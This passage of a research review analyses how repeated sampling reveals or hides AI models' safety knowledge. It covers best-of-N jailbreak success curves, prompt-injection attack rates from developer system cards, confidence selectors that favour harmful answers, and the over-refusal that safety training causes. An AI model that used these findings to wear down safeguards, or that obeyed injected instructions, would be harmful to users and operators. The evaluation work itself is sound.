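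Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. For each of seven models, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each prompt at higher temperatures. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers were still refusals, but for 14.5 to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal. At temperature 1.0, that range was 3.2 to 17.2%.

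These losses were also concentrated on certain prompts. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse in about 5.5% of its samples at temperature 1.0. If every prompt had shared that rate, 43% of prompts would have drawn at least one non-refusal in ten. The actual share was 17%. (Garbled answers count towards the 5.5% but not the 17%, but there should be few of them at this temperature.)

The method that gives the paper its name prevents most of these losses. It begins a greedy answer, keeps it if it opens like a refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples at the high temperature. At temperature 2.0, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The method preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts equally well, so it makes a model's behaviour more consistent but no better informed. The preservation score also covers only refusals that sampling loses. An evaluator looking for unused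 safety knowledge needs to know how often sampling produces a refusal where greedy decoding gives a harmful answer.

### What a majority vote amplifies

A majority vote exaggerates whichever behaviour is already more common, and the effect grows with the number of answers. At p = 0.4, a prompt passes a vote of five answers 32% of the time, but a vote of 101 answers only 2% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large jury nearly always reaches the verdict each juror is more likely to choose, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

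Jiang and colleagues' scores show this effect. Majority voting raised the full R1's score from 93.7% to 98.3% and lowered R1-1.5B's from 24.7% to 20.0%. The score of R1-8B, which averaged near 50%, barely changed.

A majority vote therefore hides any knowledge that appears in only a minority of answers. If a model refuses a request 15% of the time, refusals are the majority among five answers in 2.7% of trials, and among 21 answers in about one trial in 14,000. With 21 answers, the score is practically the same as for a request the model never refuses. Larsen's advice on sample size has the same limitation. He treats the most common label among 20 answers as the "ground truth" and finds that, for Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matches it 92.5% of the time, three answers 95.1% and ten answers 97.8%. These figures help an evaluator who wants to know the model's usual behaviour. But for the request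 that drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, the ground truth is "partial", and the refusals count as errors.

Voting can still improve answers when the model is usually right. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about the law of mainland China and Hong Kong, covering subjects such as domestic violence and consumer rights. Voting over repeated answers raised the average accuracy of 18 models. Vicuna-13B-V1.5, which was right only about 30% of the time, lost 0.6 percentage points. Vicuna-7B-V1.5 gained the most even though it was right less than half the time, probably because wrong votes can split between several options and let the correct one win without a majority. Wrong votes can't split this way when the only options are safe and unsafe.

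Cao and colleagues also compared any-of-5 with a rule that requires at least three correct answers in five. Llama-3.1-8B beat Claude-3.5-Sonnet on any-of-5, 85.0% to 81.7%, but Claude led under the stricter rule, 81.1% to 71.0%. The researchers suspect that guessing inflates small models' any-of-5 scores. If the questions have four options, random guessing would score 76% on any-of-5, slightly more than Vicuna-7B's 75.4%. But guessing would get three or more of the five answers right only 10% of the time, against 51.8% for Vicuna-7B, so Vicuna-7B evidently knew some of the law, which any-of-5 alone would not have shown.

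### Agreement in error

Majority voting relies on the idea that a model's correct answers agree while its mistakes differ from one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Each model answered every question in five mathematics and science benchmarks eight times.

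Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If n of the answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, this probability is

the sum over a of n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

With reasoning switched on, the average rose in all ten comparisons across benchmarks and model sizes, meaning that when the model was wrong, its answers were more likely to agree. For the larger model on MATH-500, the average rose from 0.297 to 0.487. The model made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two averages covered different questions, but the average still rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to questions both modes got wrong. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

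Agreement across samples is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. Althoubi cites a study by Tan and colleagues of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. On those questions, a standard method for detecting errors from disagreement did slightly worse than chance. Similarly, if a model gives harmful answers in 20 out of 20 samples, its distribution is strongly concentrated, but this could reflect either missing safety knowledge or a settled habit of compliance. Althoubi did not test harmful requests, so the numbers may not carry over to them.

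Lucky guesses set a further limit on what agreement can reveal. Suppose a model has accuracy a on questions where a guess succeeds with probability c. If it knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest, then a = K + (1 − K)c, and so

K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Any confidence signal taken from the model's output, including agreement between samples, should ideally rank correct answers above wrong ones. It can do so for answers the model knows, but a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so there the ranking is right only half the time. The best possible probability of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one is

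K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test. That gives K = 0.18, so 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses and the ceiling is 0.735. Agreement between its samples scored 0.605, which looks less poor when compared with that ceiling than with a perfect 1.

The formula for K also works for refusals, with the refusal rate on benign controls as c. A model that refuses 30% of everything has K = 0. For the model that refuses 15% of harmful requests and 1% of controls, K is 0.14, and about 94% of its refusals of harmful requests are not due to luck. Only the refusal counts for individual prompts can show whether that model recognizes one in seven harmful requests and always refuses those, or recognizes all of them but refuses each one only one time in seven.

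### Where the variation comes from

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and apart from rounding, this computation is the same for every sample. Any information about the request that the model has computed by then is therefore the same in the 3 samples that end in refusal as in the 17 that do not. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. In all seven models, the classifier ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 99% of the time. The tendency to refuse is therefore present before the model starts writing, though a model could have that tendency without representing harm.

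Samples of the same prompt diverge only once the software starts to draw words. On prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its samples at temperature 2.0 differed from the greedy response within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. An unlikely early word can therefore turn a refusal into an answer without any change in how the model processed the request.

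Models that reason in writing are different, because the text they produce becomes part of what they respond to. One sample may mention the danger and another may not, so whether the model recognizes the danger can vary between samples. The evaluator can partly check this by reading the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made R1-8B much safer, so longer reasoning does not always lead a model to use more of its safety knowledge.

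A mix of refusals and compliant answers shows that both have an appreciable probability under the settings used, provided the judge is reliable. The mix could arise because the model recognizes the harm but also tends to help, because it was trained inconsistently on an unclear norm, or because it refuses for reasons unrelated to harm. The probability may also depend more on the wording than on the request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For learning what the model knows about a request, one answer to each of 20 phrasings may therefore be more informative than 20 answers to one phrasing.

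## Why sampling favours the attacker over the defender

Someone who wants a harmful answer can also sample a model many times, and can stop at the first success. Attack success within N is the probability that at least one of N answers is harmful, so it equals 1 minus all-of-N safe. Suppose a model answers a request safely with probability p = 0.9, and someone draws 100 independent answers:

| What counts | Formula | Probability |
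|---|---|---|
| At least one safe answer (any-of-100 safe) | 1 − (1 − p)^N | practically 1 |
| Every answer safe (all-of-100 safe) | p^N | 0.00003 |
| At least one harmful answer (attack success within 100) | 1 − p^N | 0.99997 |
| Every answer harmful | (1 − p)^N | practically 0 |

The first rule (any-of-100 safe) makes the model look fully knowledgeable and the third (attack success within 100) makes it look fully breakable, although both describe the same 100 answers. Both measures exceed 95% for any p between 3% and 97%.

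The formulas for getting at least one safe answer and at least one harmful answer are the same with "safe" and "harmful" swapped, so the mathematics alone favours neither side. The attacker has the advantage because one harmful answer is enough, while the developer needs every answer to be safe. If p is the probability that a single answer is safe, keeping attack success below 5% requires a p of at least 0.9995 over 100 attempts and 0.999995 over 10,000. A p of only 0.03 gives a 95% chance of at least one safe answer in 100 attempts.

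### Keeping the answer that worked

An attacker who gets one harmful answer and 99 refusals can keep the harmful answer and ignore the rest. The attacker does have to recognise it, and someone asking for dangerous instructions may be unable to tell correct ones from plausible nonsense. But when the target is an agent that can send files or money, the attacker knows the attack has worked once the files or money arrive.

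One safe answer among 100 helps a defender only if the user receives that answer. The defender therefore needs a selector, which is a method for choosing the answer to show. Automatic tests serve this purpose for programs.

In mathematics, a model's confidence is a fairly good basis for choosing among its sampled answers, because models tend to be more confident in correct ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether this also works for safety. They trained six small models to imitate the written safety reasoning of seven stronger ones, drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, and used various selectors to pick one. Two of the selectors measure confidence. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so low perplexity indicates confidence. Self-certainty measures how strongly the model's probabilities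 concentrate on a few tokens at each step.

The table shows how each selector changed attack success on three benchmarks, relative to drawing a single answer. The figures are averages over the trained models.

| Selector | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| Perplexity | +26.2% | +31.8% | +8.0% |
| Self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
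| Comparison with the base model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |

Choosing by confidence was worse than choosing at random. On StrongReject, choosing by self-certainty nearly doubled the attack success rate. These models were evidently more confident in many of their harmful answers than in their safe ones, so a defender who relied on confidence would discard some of the safe answers that sampling had produced.

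The last selector did better. It compares the model's activations before and after safety training and picks the answer for which they differ most. Pathmanathan and Huang designed it this way because they think harmful answers are left over from before that training. It still failed to stop roughly two thirds of the successful attacks, and it lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests by 7.6% and 11.4%.

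They also found that many prompts with a harmful first answer got safe answers more than half the time when sampled again, and they take this as a sign that the models can still answer safely. Any probability p of a safe answer above one half would produce the same pattern. At p = 0.7, a single answer is harmful 30% of the time, but at least four answers out of eight are safe 94% of the time. The finding shows that a single answer is a noisy measure of p, but it doesn't show where the safe answers come from.

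### Whose knowledge the selector supplies

A developer could use a separate judge as the selector. Suppose the system draws answers until the judge marks one as safe, and then shows that answer to the user. If s and f are again the shares of safe and unsafe answers that the judge marks safe, the user receives a safe answer with probability

sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

For a model that answers safely 15% of the time, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, this probability is 77%. More draws do not raise it, because the judge is equally likely to pass a harmful answer on every draw. If s and f are equal, the judge cannot tell safe answers from harmful ones, and the probability stays at 15%.

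With a perfect judge, the probability is 100% for any p above zero, even for UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random. The judge, not the model, distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, so the developer could get the same protection by replacing every answer it rejects with a stock refusal.

One way to separate the model's contribution to safety from the judge's is to keep the judge and replace the model with one that refuses at random at the same rate. If the system is just as safe, its safety comes from the judge. If it refuses many more harmless requests, or its refusals no longer fit the request, the original model was contributing something.

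The selector that compares a model with its untrained version is harder to classify. It chooses answers without an outside judge, so its information comes from the model's own weights before and after training. But it measures distance from the untrained model, not harm, and the lower scores on ordinary tests suggest that it also rejects useful behaviour the model had before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang got larger reductions, of 42 to 56%, by choosing the best layer of the network for each model and benchmark. That choice depends on a judge's labels, so some of the knowledge in the improved selector comes from outside the model.

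### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that attack success rises with the number of attempts along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. This is useful because an attacker can automate thousands of attempts, while an evaluator must pay for and judge every answer to every request. The unbiased estimator cannot extrapolate, and the plug-in method puts the chance of success at zero for any request with no successes in the recorded attempts.

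Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, proposed a method called SABER. Let θ (theta) be the probability that one attempt at a request succeeds, so that θ = 1 − p. SABER assumes that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a θ close to zero. The average probability that a request withstands all N attempts is then

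Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this simplifies, and attack success within N is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives a single attempt an average success rate of 9.1%. The next table compares this case with one in which every request has the same 9.1% success rate.

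| Attempts | Attack success if requests vary | Attack success if all share one rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

When requests vary in difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually reduces the share that have produced no unsafe answer to about 40% of its previous value, because the requests that are easiest to break fail early and leave the harder ones. In the same example, the chance of getting at least one safe answer in 10 attempts (any-of-10 safe) is 99.98%. This figure depends on the opposite end of the distribution, where θ is close to 1 and the model hardly ever answers safely, and very few requests fall there.

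To apply the method, an evaluator makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that best fit the counts. The version that usually works best needs only α and the success rate already observed within n attempts:

success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. SABER's twelve errors in the results table average 1.66 percentage points, which matches the abstract, though the introduction gives 1.25. Plug-in estimates were off by an average of 12.04 points. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

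The method also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case it predicted 95% success after 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. In another it predicted 382, and the actual number was 320.

A single-attempt success rate can't replace this kind of estimate, because repetition raises the success rate of some attacks faster than others. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one within 15 attempts. The order of two models could reverse in the same way, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for an attacker who keeps trying.

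### Why the average follows a power law

If each attempt at a request has probability θ of succeeding, the probability that the model withstands k attempts is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially with k. When θ is 0.01, that probability is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The average over many requests falls far more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

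After k attempts, attacks have almost certainly succeeded on requests whose per-attempt success rate θ is well above 1/k, and have probably failed on those with θ well below it. The share of requests on which every attempt has failed is therefore close to the share with θ below about 1/k. If the share of requests with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the share with no successful attack after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this distribution of θ near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. They also confirm, with data from several commercial models, that the chance of every attempt failing on a given request falls exponentially with k, at a rate specific to that request.

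Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its average did not follow a power law because attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the curve.

The exponent α therefore depends on the requests as well as the model. If an evaluator added 100 requests that the model almost never fulfils, α would fall and the model would appear to resist repeated attempts better, even though it had not changed. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge they used.

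### A dispute over the law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that the power law is only approximate. It assumes that each request has a barrier an attempt must cross, and that barrier heights follow a bell curve. The success probabilities then follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as N grows instead of settling at a fixed α.

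Biroli tested this on two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 attempts per request. For one of the models, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within a few hundred to a thousand attempts, without levelling off. Biroli also fitted both laws to the first 100 attempts and used them to predict the rest. In predicting the share of requests for which no attempt had yet succeeded, the new law was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta law by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

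Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported earlier in 2026 that the power law turns into an exponential at large N. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in the data. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential began at a larger N in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. The limited number of requests may also explain the Llama exception, since a larger set might have included requests on which every attempt failed.

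The evidence comes from small open models, and the measured rates of unsafe answers depend heavily on the judge. On the same answers, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another 0.3%. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The smaller model produced an unsafe answer to its hardest request after about 100 attempts according to the first judge, but would take about 20,000 according to the second. Biroli's law predicted better than the Beta law under both judges, so the choice between them doesn't depend on which judge is right, although the fitted barrier height partly does.

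The disagreement matters little to an evaluator who needs only a tenfold extrapolation, because the Beta law is accurate to within a couple of points over that range. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how many requests would still fail after 10,000 or more attempts.

### Figures from developers

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. The test measures whether the agent carries out a harmful action its user never requested, not whether it refuses a harmful request. It uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The last column below shows what the success rate within 15 attempts would be if every attempt had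 the same chance of success.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if all attempts shared one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through public services that may have had some. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the observed 20.0% is far below the 38% expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, so its failures must cluster in certain scenarios. The gap between the observed and expected rates for Opus 5 is too small to interpret because its single-attempt rate was rounded to 0.2%.

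A second test in the same document shows the clustering more clearly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With written reasoning switched on, 7.03% of the attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. Seventeen scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, though almost certainly none would have if every scenario had shared that rate. In the other 23, about one attempt in eight succeeded. Against Opus 5, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but those successes occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A developer who published only the 0.56% would omit that a persistent attacker got through in about a third of the scenarios.

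Anthropic also repeated the test with an additional safeguard that inspects what the agent reads before the agent acts on it. The number of affected scenarios fell from 13 to 4 for Opus 5. Users benefit from this, but as with an external selector, the improvement is a result of the whole system, not the model alone. For Claude Mythos 5, the safeguard slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of affected scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The number of affected scenarios is a noisy measure because a single successful attempt can change it.

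These figures predate stronger Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Earlier models did much worse, although on different tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, 99% would have succeeded within 100 attempts.

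The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, with no additional safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. The model's weights were the same in both settings, so a high success rate in one setting is a poor guide to what the model can recognise in another.

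### Requiring every attempt to succeed

An evaluator can also make the attacker's task harder. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object that a prompt which works once in ten attempts normally counts the same as one that works every time. Their rule, described earlier, counts an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful. If each verdict applies to a fresh answer, the probability of success is (1 − p)^k, which equals 1 minus any-of-k safe. This rule is the strictest for attackers and the most lenient for the model, because one safe answer defeats the attack.

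If an attack counts as successful only when all k sampled answers are harmful, the share of successful attacks falls as k grows, towards the share of requests that the model always answers harmfully. These are the requests for which the model most plausibly lacks safety knowledge, though it could also have that knowledge and consistently fail to use it.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested several attacks on open models and compared the success rates measured with one verdict and with ten. Using ten verdicts lowered measured attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the attacks. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, and they conclude that randomness in the judge had caused all of it. This also suggests that the ten verdicts were mostly on the same answer, because ten fresh answers should have varied in harmfulness even with a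 perfectly consistent judge, unless every prompt either always worked or never did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how consistent a judge's verdicts are than about how reliably an attack works.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because the paper gives two different sizes for the test set. The main text gives ten requests, in which case a single changed verdict could move a rate by ten percentage points, but an appendix gives 1,000.

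The right rule depends on the harm. If one set of weapon instructions is enough to cause harm, any single success matters, and requiring ten successes in a row would understate the danger. If an attacker has only one chance with each victim, the single-attempt rate is more relevant. The all-attempts rule suits someone who wants to know whether a prompt works reliably.

### What a harmful answer shows about knowledge

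One harmful answer in many attempts shows that the model's protection is unreliable, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model has safety knowledge. One safe answer in many attempts is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose a model with safety knowledge answers safely 99% of the time, and a model without it does so 10% of the time. In 100 attempts, the first model gives at least one harmful answer with probability 0.63, and the second is practically certain to. An attack is therefore only 1.6 times as likely to succeed within 100 attempts on the model without safety knowledge as on the model with it. Within 1,000 attempts, both models are practically certain to give a harmful answer, so a successful attack is almost no evidence either way.

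As with any-of-N safe, the full count would separate the two models, because the second would almost never answer safely 99 times in 100.

Most attacks also change the prompt, so the measured p belongs to the altered version and may be very different from the p for the plain request. The change may hide the harm from the model, or it may leave the harm recognisable but make the model more likely to comply. In the first case the model lacks knowledge about the altered version, though it may recognise the harm in the plain one. In the second it has the knowledge and fails to use it. A harmful answer counts equally towards the attack success rate in either case, so telling them apart requires a test of whether the model recognises the harm in the altered prompt.

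## Asking, prompting and probing: other tests of unused safety knowledge

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognises the harm in a request is to ask it. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-7B and R1-8B, two reasoning models that comply with most harmful requests, on 50 harmful and 50 benign queries from WildJailbreak. In the first test, the models answered a yes/no question about whether the query had harmful intent. The second test used the models' probabilities, much as Hu and Levy recommend. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, ending with the words "I think this instruction is", and compared the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. They then calculated how often a harmful query scored higher than a benign one. Like d′, this measures how well a model separates the two kinds of query.

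On both tests, the reasoning models did about as well as two ordinary chat models of similar size. In and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to use it while they reason.

The benign queries make this better evidence than a count of refusals of harmful requests alone, but the sample is small. An accuracy of 80% on 100 queries is compatible with a true accuracy between 71% and 87%, so models that differ by several points could easily score about the same. As with the agents in *SEAM*, a correct answer to a direct question also does not show that the model recognised the harm when it complied.

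Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, came closer to testing this by using only queries that a model had already answered harmfully. They showed the model each query again, along with the reasoning it had written, and asked whether that reasoning had considered safety enough. The models identified the risk in 45 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The 100% comes from a single query, the only one of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts that Qwen3-8B had answered harmfully. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (called R1-8B in other studies) are more reliable. It identified the risk in 82% of about 180 failures on AdvBench, whose requests are plainly harmful, but in only 45% of its failures on WildJailbreak.

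In more than half the WildJailbreak cases where a disguised request had worked, the model still missed the risk when it reread the request and its own reasoning, so it may not have known the disguised version was risky. The 82% is harder to interpret because the audit used no harmless queries, and a model asked to look for safety problems may report them even in harmless queries.

### Telling the model to judge first

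If a model has safety knowledge that it doesn't use, a reminder might be enough to make it use that knowledge. Before each request, In and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful or benign before responding. Across 560 harmful requests from two benchmarks, average compliance fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for R1-7B and from 82.7% to 51.0% for R1-8B.

These are large effects for one added instruction, but both models still complied with more than half the harmful requests. The test also measured compliance only with harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts change how readily a model refuses much more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. An instruction that mentions harm could work the same way.

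A later experiment in the same paper did include harmless prompts. In and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 examples in which the reasoning restates the problem and judges whether it is harmful before continuing. Nine tenths of the examples were harmful, and a second version of the training left out the benign ones. They measured over-refusal on the 250 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but are safe. The first two columns below come from their results, counting every answer that did not comply as a refusal. The last two are calculated from those rates with the signal detection formulas.

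| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses safe prompts | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, untrained | 20.9% | 0.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| R1-7B, trained | 82.9% | 30.4% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| R1-7B, trained without benign examples | 95.9% | 77.6% | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| R1-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| R1-8B, trained | 90.2% | 12.0% | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| R1-8B, trained without benign examples | 92.2% | 74.8% | 0.7 | −1.0 |

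The criterion fell steeply in every trained version, so the models became much more likely to refuse. Only R1-8B clearly improved at separating harmful requests from safe prompts, and only when the training included benign examples. The d′ values for the untrained models are rough because they depend on one refusal in 250 safe prompts. With three refusals, they would be about 1.4.

The improvement in R1-8B is the best evidence in the paper that training can get a model to use safety knowledge it already has, but the training may also have added new knowledge, because GPT-4o, a more capable model, wrote the judgments of harmfulness in the training examples. Miao and colleagues avoided this by having each model write its own safety analyses. After two stages of training, Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 42.8% to 23.2%. Its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts also fell slightly,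 from 3.2% to 2.0%, so a general increase in refusals cannot explain the drop in harmful answers. Some outside information still entered the training, because existing datasets determined which queries got a safety analysis.

### Removing the reasoning

An evaluator can also remove whatever might be stopping a model from using its knowledge. Jiang and colleagues suspected that written reasoning was the obstacle, so they made models skip it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. On the 60 StrongReject requests, R1-7B's mean share of safe answers rose from 35.3% to 99.3%, and its all-of-5 score rose from 15.0% to 96.7%. The mean share for R1-1.5B, the smallest model, rose from 24.7% to 95.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, R1-7B's mean share of safe answers rose from 48.4% to 92.4%.

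The scores cover only harmful requests, so they do not show whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless ones. If they did not, the result would be strong evidence that the models already had the knowledge, since the weights were the same and the change to the prompt contained no information about harm.

The scoring may also account for some of the rise. Across the R1 models as a group, 22.4% of normal responses paired unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Without the reasoning, these responses would count as safe even if the answers stayed the same. If R1-7B had the same share of them, they would explain about a third of its 64-point gain.

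Longer reasoning also made answers safer, which counts against the idea that reasoning simply suppresses safety knowledge. When Jiang and colleagues forced the models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped, R1-70B's share of safe answers rose from 60.0% to 88.3%. R1-7B's share rose only from 35.3% to 45.0%, and its all-of-5 score did not change.

Removing the reasoning does not work everywhere. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) tried it on models that reason about both images and text, under attacks designed to get past their training. The average attack success rate fell only from 44.0% to 31.1%, and accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell from 63.5% to 54.4%.

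### Twenty samples against one short cue

The same paper contains the most direct challenge to any-of-N safe. The researchers stopped three models partway through their reasoning about attack prompts from HADES, a benchmark that hides part of a harmful request in an image. They then sampled candidates for the next step of reasoning and scored them with the classifier Llama-Guard-3. The best of 20 candidates stayed below the safety threshold, but after the cue "Wait, think safely", two candidates were enough to reach it.

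The researchers conclude that safe continuations exist but have almost no probability under attack. If so, a model can have safety knowledge that no practical number of samples would reveal.

The experiment does not establish that the probability was close to zero. As shown earlier, 20 independent failures on one prompt are compatible with a probability as high as 14%. The candidates were also single reasoning steps, and a model can write an unsafe step but still finish with a safe answer. Whole responses to the same benchmark were often safe. For R1-Onevision, one of the three models, the paper reports an attack success rate of 69.1%, counting an attack as successful if any of three responses contains harmful content. All three responses were safe on the other 31% of requests, without any cue. The best-of-20 scores are probably averages over many prompts, which could hide prompts on which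 safe steps were common.

It also matters that the cue mentions safety. Phrases such as "Wait, think again" left the models below the threshold, so a pause alone was not enough. "Think safely" doesn't identify the danger, so a model that goes on to name the danger must supply that information itself. A model that merely refuses doesn't need that information, and may have learned that "safely" tends to come before a refusal.

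Inserting the cue into harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations. The full method, SafeThink, does not do this routinely, because it adds the cue only when Llama-Guard-3 scores a step as unsafe. With SafeThink running, R1-Onevision's accuracy in visual mathematics hardly changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. This shows the classifier seldom interferes with mathematics problems, but it does not show that the model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones once it has seen the cue. With a stricter classifier that intervened more often, accuracy fell to 61.4%.

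Much of SafeThink's success may therefore depend on the classifier's knowledge. The paper also tests a method that uses no classifier and simply starts every response with "Let's think about safety first". This general reminder lowered average attack success only from 44.0% to 31.8%, while SafeThink lowered it to 5.3%. The comparison is not exact, since SafeThink can also repeat its cue and intervene later in the reasoning.

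The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce 20 unsafe samples and still have the relevant safety knowledge, because the same weights produced safe steps after a three-word cue. It is weaker evidence that the models had recognised the harm before the cue.

### A refusal signal that disappears

A model's activations might show whether it had recognised the harm before it complied. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether its response was a refusal. They used 256 examples, consisting of refusals of AdvBench requests and normal answers from a general collection of conversations. The probe was right more than 95% of the time on similar, unseen examples.

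The researchers then ran the probe at every token while reasoning models worked through harmful prompts. In models with poor safety scores, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, the fixed text that closes the reasoning section. In the safer models, it fell little or not at all.

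This is weaker evidence of unused safety knowledge than it looks, because the probe was trained to detect refusals rather than harm. In its training data, every refusal was about a dangerous subject and every normal answer was about an ordinary one, so a high score might mean only that the text was about something dangerous. The probe was also trained on the last token of each example, so its scores in the middle of a long chain of reasoning may not mean the same thing.

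Millière and Rathkopf warn that information in the activations may have little effect on what the model does. An evaluator therefore also has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

Yin and colleagues found a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that lowered the refusal score just before the answer. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the success rate of attacks on R1-7B and R1-8B from between 19 and 38% to below 10%, so these heads help determine whether the model refuses. The link to knowledge of harm is less certain, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on refusal and measured the results on harmful prompts. The altered model might also refuse harmless requests. It might write less coherently, which would also lower attack success. The researchers limited how many heads they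 switched off because removing too many can make the text incoherent.

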